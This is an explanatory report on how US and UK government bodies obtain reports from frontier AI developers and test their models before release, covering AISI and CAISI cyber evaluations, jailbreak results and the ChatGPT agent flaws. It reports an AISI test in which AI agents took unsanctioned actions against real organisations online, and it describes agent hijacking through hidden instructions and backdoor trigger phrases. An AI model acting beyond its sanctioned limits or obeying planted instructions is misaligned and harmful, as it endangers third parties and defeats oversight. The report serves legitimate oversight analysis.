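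That press release, of 9 September 2024, announced a proposed rule to make the reporting regular. The Federal Register (2024) published the proposal two days later. American companies and anyone located in the United States would have had to email the Bureau every quarter if they planned within six months to start a training run above 10^26 operations or to acquire a large cluster. The Bureau would then have sent them questions, which they would have had 30 days to answer. They would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters.

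The questions had to cover the subjects in the order but "may not be limited to" them. This was probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because officials could have changed their questions as the technology changed, without waiting for a new rule. The proposal also closed two possible loopholes in how computation was counted. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, since counting the pair as one would halve the total and exempt the trillion-parameter model above from reporting. Training would include later stages, such as adjusting a model in response to human feedback.

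The timetable was slow for a fast-moving industry. A company that decided on 16 April to start a month-long run could have finished it before the next notification was due on 15 July, and its detailed answers might not have reached the Bureau until late August. In its comment on the rule, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asked for companies to report unforeseen behaviour within a week of discovering it. It also asked for the raw data from red-team tests, which would have let officials check a company's conclusions.

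Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to compulsory reporting in principle. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer, and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to ask only for standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers.

### What the reports could be worth

Reporting under the Act was compulsory, which was its main advantage over the voluntary promises that developers had already made to the government. The Bureau chose the questions, and a company could not decline to answer one because it was awkward. Anyone who wilfully refused risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The prison term was the more serious threat to executives, since a frontier developer could easily pay the fine.

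The answers would still have come from the companies, and neither the order nor the proposed rule set out any way of checking them, even though section 705 also allows the government to inspect premises and records and to take sworn testimony. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, so companies were unlikely to invent test results. With less legal risk, they could have run undemanding tests, or described how a security system was meant to work rather than how it did. Officials who had only a questionnaire would have struggled to notice either.

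Mehra argues that the paperwork could have been expensive and delayed products, though she gives no figures. The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work. Companies with the money for such large training runs could afford the reports even if they took ten times as long as estimated.

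Spying was a more serious danger, because the answers would have put the locations of large clusters and details of how several companies protected their model weights in one agency's files. Section 705 punishes officials who leak confidential answers, but that would not deter a foreign intelligence service. More than seven months after sending out the first survey, the Bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and invited suggestions on how to collect and store it.

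### Revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The Bureau had taken public comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024 but had not issued a final version, and the rule never took effect. The reporting duty rested on one president's instruction to use a general power, so it could be removed without the vote in Congress needed to repeal a statute.

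The revocation left section 705 unchanged. Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705's wording, however, extends the power to gather information for two years after the Act lapses. In November 2026 the Bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, Newsroom America reported. By then the administration had chosen voluntary early review for frontier AI, under an executive order of June 2026.

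## The UK AI Security Institute's access to unreleased models

Two days after President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British government wanted its own researchers to test new models and relied on the companies' consent to get them. UK AISI grew out of that plan and still has no legal power to demand a model. It has nevertheless tested many leading models before their release, and its published results are among the most detailed from any government.

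### The promises at Bletchley Park

In June 2023, before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. In October he argued that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". His government had already put £100 million into a taskforce that could recruit AI researchers, and at the summit he turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

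On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments including the United States and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI backed a statement on safety testing. China, which had signed a more general declaration the day before, did not back it. All of the backers accepted that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release, especially for dangers to national security. The statement set no minimum time for testing and no penalty for companies that withdrew, and it did not specify what kind of access testers would get.

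Politico reported in April 2024 that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to let the institute test their newest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that such testing was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. The British institute's first results, published that May, covered five unnamed models that were already public.

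The companies had some reason for caution. Developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so early testing may examine a version that nobody will use. Testing later may delay a valuable release. The Financial Times had reported in February 2024 that developers wanted to know more about the institute's tests, including how long they would take and what feedback would follow.

The institute's access improved in the summer of 2024. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release that June. By the end of the year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before their launches. Anthropic signed a memorandum with the British government in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are explicitly not legally binding. In May 2026, Microsoft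 said it had signed an agreement with the institute similar to its new one with the US government, according to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.

The companies gave the institute access voluntarily, presumably because they expected to benefit. The institute had hired senior researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it could consult government specialists in weapons and intelligence whom a company could not easily employ. Its testers also find flaws that a developer can fix before customers or criminals discover them. Cooperation may also have made legislation seem less urgent. These are decent reasons, but a company could quickly set them aside if a rival were about to launch first.

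### What the institute receives

Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their work with the institute in September 2025, and both accounts describe much deeper access than testers had in 2024. Anthropic provided versions of its models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also shared documents on how the safeguards worked, along with live scores from its classifiers, the filters that flag dangerous requests. Its staff were in daily contact with the testers. OpenAI provided "helpful-only" models, which it had trained not to refuse requests, and switched off some safeguards so that testers could examine the rest.

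OpenAI also let the testers read its safety monitors' reasoning traces, the text a monitor generates before blocking or allowing an answer. The traces show why an attack failed, whereas a tester who sees only a refusal has to guess. OpenAI gave the institute this kind of access before launching ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The testers found seven attacks that each worked across many kinds of harmful request, according to the system card, the safety report that accompanied the launch.

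Running models without their usual protections also carries risks for the testers. In 2026 the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running with its misuse classifiers disabled. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. A company that hands over an unprotected model therefore has to trust the institute's security, which gives it another argument for limiting access.

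The institute often has little time to test a model. It had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four days with a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November 2026 (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). In those four days it made twelve attempts at one test, and half of them took more than 15 hours. The attempts would have taken about a week if run one after another, so the testers must have run several at once. Four days is enough to run automated tests that the institute has already built, but not to follow up a surprising result with a new experiment.

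A developer may also improve a model after the testers have finished. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its announcement in April 2026, and Anthropic then shared a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training. AISI found that the newer version did better on cyber tests. Officials who had read only the first assessment would have underestimated the model's cyber capabilities.

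The published accounts cover access to models and safeguards but include little about security information or plans for the next model. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October 2026 that the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Irving probably knows more about the companies than most outsiders, but he was giving his own judgement, not the result of an inspection. The institute also has no say over launches. When it set out its approach in February 2024, it described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator, and left release decisions to the companies.

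### What the tests have shown

The institute can run the same tests on models from different developers, whereas no single company can test its rivals' unreleased models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of such tests. Models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The testers had broken the safeguards of every system they tried, although some had become much harder to break. Experts needed about ten minutes to find an attack that worked across biological misuse requests on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

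To track progress in hacking, the institute estimates a "time horizon". It first measures how long human experts need for each task, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, such as 80 per cent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported, and newer models then beat the revised trend as well. The revision makes a large difference over a year:

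2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times longer tasks

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times longer tasks

A ministry that used the slower rate for its plans in November would have expected less than half the growth implied by the estimate made three months later. The institute calls these measures inexact because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard.

Early tests of closed models also give some warning about open-weight models, which anyone can download. In the institute's internal evaluations in 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed ones. AISI later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that this gap did not predict whether open-weight models would match more recent jumps in ability. If the lag roughly holds, finding that a closed model is dangerous without its safeguards gives the government several months to prepare for a similar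 open-weight model, whose safeguards any user can remove.

Mythos Preview brought one of those jumps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Each exercise tests one skill, whereas a real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built a more realistic test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

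Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the improvement on The Last Ones.

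The institute noted that its test networks had no defenders watching for intruders and that models were not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but that nobody could yet be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. It also warned that undefended test networks would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

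### The Zero Energy test

The institute spent five months building a harder test network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend their networks, reviewed the design. Earlier test networks contained a weakness that the institute had planted for models to find. As *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains, Zero Energy had no planted route in, so a model had to find one its designers had missed.

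GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all twelve runs without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all eleven runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a 78 per cent success rate would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's real success rate under these conditions is probably higher than 78 per cent.

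The attacks were also cheap. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold for much longer.

Three conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a real company. The network had no active defenders to detect and shut out an intruder, a setup error gave the models more starting access than the institute had intended, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that, without those safeguards, the results do not reflect what the public versions would do. They come closer to showing what a thief with the model weights could do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra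 resists attempts to bypass its safeguards significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Zero Energy did not test this.

The result was directly relevant to OpenAI's own assessment of the risk. OpenAI gives a model its "Critical" cyber rating if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at launch in November. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private security company Irregular, had been more reassuring about the earlier model, reporting dangerous abilities but no successful attacks against "fully hardened targets".

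UK AISI concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second part of OpenAI's definition better than the first, because Zero Energy was a simulation, not a real-world system. They don't necessarily contradict Irregular's findings, since "hardened" has no standard meaning and a network without active defenders may not count as fully hardened. Still, the results are strong evidence that at least some networks built to good security standards are no longer safe from these models.

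OpenAI had already called GPT-6.2 Astra dangerous, so the government was confirming a company's warning. Testing before release would matter more if a developer declared a model safe and the institute disagreed. The institute could then tell the developer, warn ministers or publish its results, but it could not delay the launch. By the time it published, the institute had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, though it expected to test other companies' models later.

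### Washington asks to test first

Even a willing company may not be free to share its models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of approved partners on 1 September 2026. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not let UK AISI test the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had received access. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), British officials worried that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models.

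A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request is therefore well attested, although the White House did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

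The senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. Asked to justify this, the official said it was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, the policy had apparently not stopped British testing before Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic had written in its announcement of the model that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

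The American reasoning makes some sense. A model that can find unknown flaws in software gives a head start to whoever has it first, and each additional tester adds to the risk of a leak. But Britain runs much of the same software and also needs to repair it early, so a delay that protects American networks leaves British ones exposed for longer. The request was for a delay, not a permanent ban, but if a company launches as soon as the American tests end, British testers get no time with the model before release.

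Neither company had a published legal duty to comply with the request. But earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so Anthropic had good reason to take an informal request seriously.

The administration reversed its position within weeks. On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety efforts. Butcher credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and writes that the restored access covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, which is better evidence than these reports that access had resumed, at least to OpenAI's models. The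 reports mention no written commitment that would prevent another such request.

### Whether Britain will legislate

Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would introduce a bill within a year to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an independent public body. The government had apparently not published the bill by early December 2026, and the institute was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

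Narayan planned to say in a speech on 12 October 2026 that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves. But The Telegraph expected him to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would only require companies running critical infrastructure to report more of the security breaches that involve AI. The amendments, as described, would not give UK AISI a right to test anything. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to pursue common international safety standards when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, but that promise also falls well short of a domestic law on access.

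A statute could fix several weaknesses of the present arrangement by guaranteeing a minimum testing period, requiring developers to supply versions without safeguards, and obliging them to submit a new version if a model improved after testing. Google DeepMind would find such a law hard to avoid because its headquarters are in London. American companies might respond by launching later in Britain, or by sending lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend. The institute would lose a good deal if developers replaced daily technical contact with the minimum the law required.

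A British law would also have done little about the request in September. If the US government forbids an American company to share a model that British law requires it to share, the company will almost certainly obey the US government and keep the model out of Britain. To prevent that, Britain would need the US government to commit to letting both countries test new models before release.

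## US testing agreements with AI developers

CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, also tests unreleased models only with their developers' consent. It has far less money than the British institute, but other US agencies can share classified knowledge with it about weapons and cyberattacks, which few other testers have.

### The first agreements

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. Each company had signed a memorandum of understanding, which states what the parties intend to do and usually creates no legal duties. The institute was to receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Its staff would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and with British colleagues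 to suggest safety improvements.

Within months, the American and British institutes used this access to publish reports on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They found that o1 solved 45 per cent of a public set of hacking exercises, while the best of the other models they tried solved 35 per cent. The American testers also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to do this) that anyone could find online. Customers and officials elsewhere in government could compare these results with the companies' own.

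NIST described the agreements as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which placed compulsory requirements on developers. The agreements remained in place after the order was revoked because they depended on the companies' consent.

### Renegotiation and three more companies

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that CAISI had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI and Anthropic were still participating under "updated MOUs". Meta was not among the five companies.

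The government has not said which clauses changed in the renegotiation, but the office's current instructions give some idea of its priorities. NIST wants it to assess how American AI compares with foreign systems and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Defending American companies against foreign regulators gives the office a reason to play down bad test results.

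The announcement in May described the main terms:

- CAISI can test models before release and assess them again afterwards.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards or none.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

The Commerce Department created the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024, with members from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce lets a small office borrow a nuclear physicist or a virologist when it needs one. It also lets those agencies learn about a new model without each having to negotiate with every developer.

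The texts of the agreements are not public, so outsiders do not know how many days CAISI gets with a model or whether a company can object to a report. They also do not know whether a developer must offer a model that it uses only internally. CAISI has evaluated some models that were still unreleased in May, but the companies may have been planning to launch them later. The announcement did not mention inspections of how developers protect their model weights. As far as outsiders can tell, the agreements give the government mostly safety information and little security information.

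By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. NIST did not break the figure down by company or explain what counts as an evaluation. An evaluation could be a day of automated tests or several weeks of work by weapons specialists, so the total is a poor measure of how closely CAISI examined any one model.

The office has done this work with few resources. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, which it describes as small, but gives no headcount. None of the six was hiring at the end of September 2026. At $250,000 per person, including overheads, the office's whole budget would cover 40 staff and leave nothing for computing.

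CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly had to leave after four days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the office as well, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Frequent turnover is a particular problem for CAISI because it relies on companies' goodwill, and each new director has to win their trust again.

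### If a company withdraws

NIST says companies take part "on a voluntary basis", and the government has not published any penalty for leaving. If a developer withdrew, CAISI could still test its public products as a paying customer, but it would lose access to unreleased models and to versions without safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid a public dispute could stay in the agreement but hand over each model only two days before launch.

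Developers have commercial reasons to accept testing. NIST announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, to help evaluate AI models during procurement. A developer that refused testing might find it harder to sell to federal agencies. Good relations with CAISI can also help a company in trouble. The office later played a part in ending the export controls that took Anthropic's newest models offline.

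The agreements are legally voluntary, but a company that depends on federal contracts may not feel free to leave. The administration has shown that it will punish a developer over a disagreement. Earlier in 2026, it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports. That dispute was not about testing, but executives at other companies presumably noticed it.

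### Testing for nuclear risks

The case for government testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret. In April 2024, four months before the first CAISI agreements, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for nuclear risks. Anthropic later told WIRED that it had put a version of Claude in a top-secret computing environment for the agency. Specialists there could ask questions based on classified knowledge without revealing them to the company. The detailed results are not public, so outsiders do not know how much the model could have helped a weapons programme.

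The agency then helped Anthropic build a classifier to identify worrying conversations about nuclear technology. It gave the company a list of signs that distinguish these conversations from harmless ones, such as a student asking how fission works or a doctor asking about radioactive medicines. Anthropic could use the list outside classified systems, so it could draw on some of the agency's knowledge without learning the secrets behind it. The company built the classifier from the list and tested it on artificial conversations.

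In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous queries and flagged no harmless ones. Because it missed some dangerous queries, it needs other safeguards alongside it.

The absence of false alarms is also less certain than it looks. When an error never occurs in a test of n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If a test contained 100 harmless conversations, the upper limit would be:

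3 ÷ 100 = 3 per cent

The classifier could raise up to 30,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. When Anthropic used it on real conversations, it raised some false alarms after events in the Middle East prompted more people to ask about nuclear weapons. Anthropic dealt with these by having another system review flagged conversations together, which gave more context than one conversation alone.

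Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection in WIRED. She argued that if Claude had never seen sensitive nuclear material in training, its failure to reveal any would show that it lacked the knowledge, not that the agency's questions were thorough. This is a fair criticism of any reassuring result. But a model might still assemble a dangerous answer from scattered public sources, and specialists with clearances are best able to recognise one. The classifier is also useful whatever Claude knew in 2024, because Anthropic can apply it to later models that may know more.

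### A flaw in ChatGPT agent

Government testers can also find problems without secret knowledge. CAISI, like UK AISI, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for a user. This helped CAISI's staff understand how the product worked before they attacked the released version.

The testers found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker, but CAISI demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

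OpenAI itself described the flaws CAISI found in September 2025 and had little reason to exaggerate them, so its account is good evidence that the testing was useful. Customers were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws, which shows why the agreements cover testing after release. However, OpenAI could have kept the episode private, and a company that fixed a more embarrassing flaw might well do so. The published examples therefore can't show how often CAISI finds something serious.

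### Testing Chinese models without their developers' help

CAISI has no agreements with Chinese developers, but many of them publish their model weights, so it can test those models without one. In September 2025 it reported on several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the study. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those on American models to follow such instructions.

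CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows in more detail how such an evaluation works. The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers. They repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, because the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. These steps matter because a government that wants to show that its country is ahead could easily make a foreign model look weak by running it badly.

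Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own software tests. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
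|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing real software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known flaws (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored about 6 percentage points below GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points below it on PortBench, the private one. One possible reason is that public questions and answers end up in training data, which lets a model do well without having the skill. PortBench also measures a different kind of work, so this contamination may explain only part of the larger gap. Still, private tests are one of the most useful things a government office can maintain.

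To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI estimates how difficult each task is and gives each model an overall rating. A 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, so its chance of success is:

10 ÷ (10 + 1) ≈ 91 per cent

By this method, GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI's evaluation provided missing information, since Z.ai had published no results for cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

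CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, and none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did.

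CAISI had the weights of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which gave it better access in one respect than it had used for the models of its American partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. It tested the American models through cloud services, with the companies' outer filters off for the capability tests but the models' training to refuse dangerous requests still in place. It could have removed GLM-5.2's refusal training but chose not to, so its results may understate what a determined user could get from the model, particularly in biology.

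#### What the weights do not reveal

Researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2's ability to investigate cyberattacks, suggested that Z.ai might have trained the model on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, a technique known as distillation. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and nobody has proved the suggestion. Because a model's weights contain no readable record of its training data, an agency would need Z.ai's records, a witness or logs from the American companies to determine whether Z.ai did so.

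CAISI did not test Z.ai's online service, so its report does not show whether the service behaves differently from the downloaded model or what Z.ai does with customers' data. Hidden instructions are even harder to find, because a developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Testers who did not know the phrase would probably miss the instructions, even with access to the model's weights.

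CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, had to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, before its weights were available, which limited their assessment. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The testers published their results on 23 July. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their overall cyber rating was based on ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than their ratings of other models.

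Even so, they found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. The first model to finish it was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about three months earlier. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

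GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in the first July report and 24 per cent in the second, probably because the testers ran the model differently. The discrepancy does not change the ranking, but it suggests that a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence of a real difference.

### The limits of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar reported that White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model evaluations. A week earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency to create classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The pause was to last while the government put the order into effect, though CAISI could continue to test models and share results with other agencies.

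According to Gizmodo, the newspaper's unnamed sources said officials were worried about people using advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not directly confirm or deny the pause, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans. Some officials objected privately that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

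The security concern justifies some secrecy, since foreign spies could learn from a report about an unreleased model which company had something worth stealing. Companies may also be more open with testers if they know the results will stay private. But a score on a public test helps an attacker very little, especially once the model is on sale and attackers can try it themselves. The government could have delayed sensitive findings without stopping every report.

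Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued for publishing CAISI's results in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted it to work with CAISI. But he argued that open results helped other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before the pause became public. This was partly in its own interest, since a company would rather deal with one technical office than with several agencies.

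The pause was less complete than the first reports suggested. CAISI (2026) published its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later. The full GLM-5.2 report included scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their outer safeguards off. So CAISI could still publish some results for American models if it was comparing them with a Chinese one. The government has not said whether this was a deliberate exception.

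CAISI then seems to have stopped publishing new evaluations. In August, members of Congress began asking why it no longer released its reports, and ABC News said in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. In early December, the latest model evaluation on NIST's news list was still that of Kimi K3. The only government assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra available to Americans that month was from UK AISI.

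The office, now called CAISSI, still publishes research on testing methods. In October the data company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks it produced in partnership with the office, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. On 24 November the office asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Such guides may improve private testing, but they do not assess how dangerous a particular model is.

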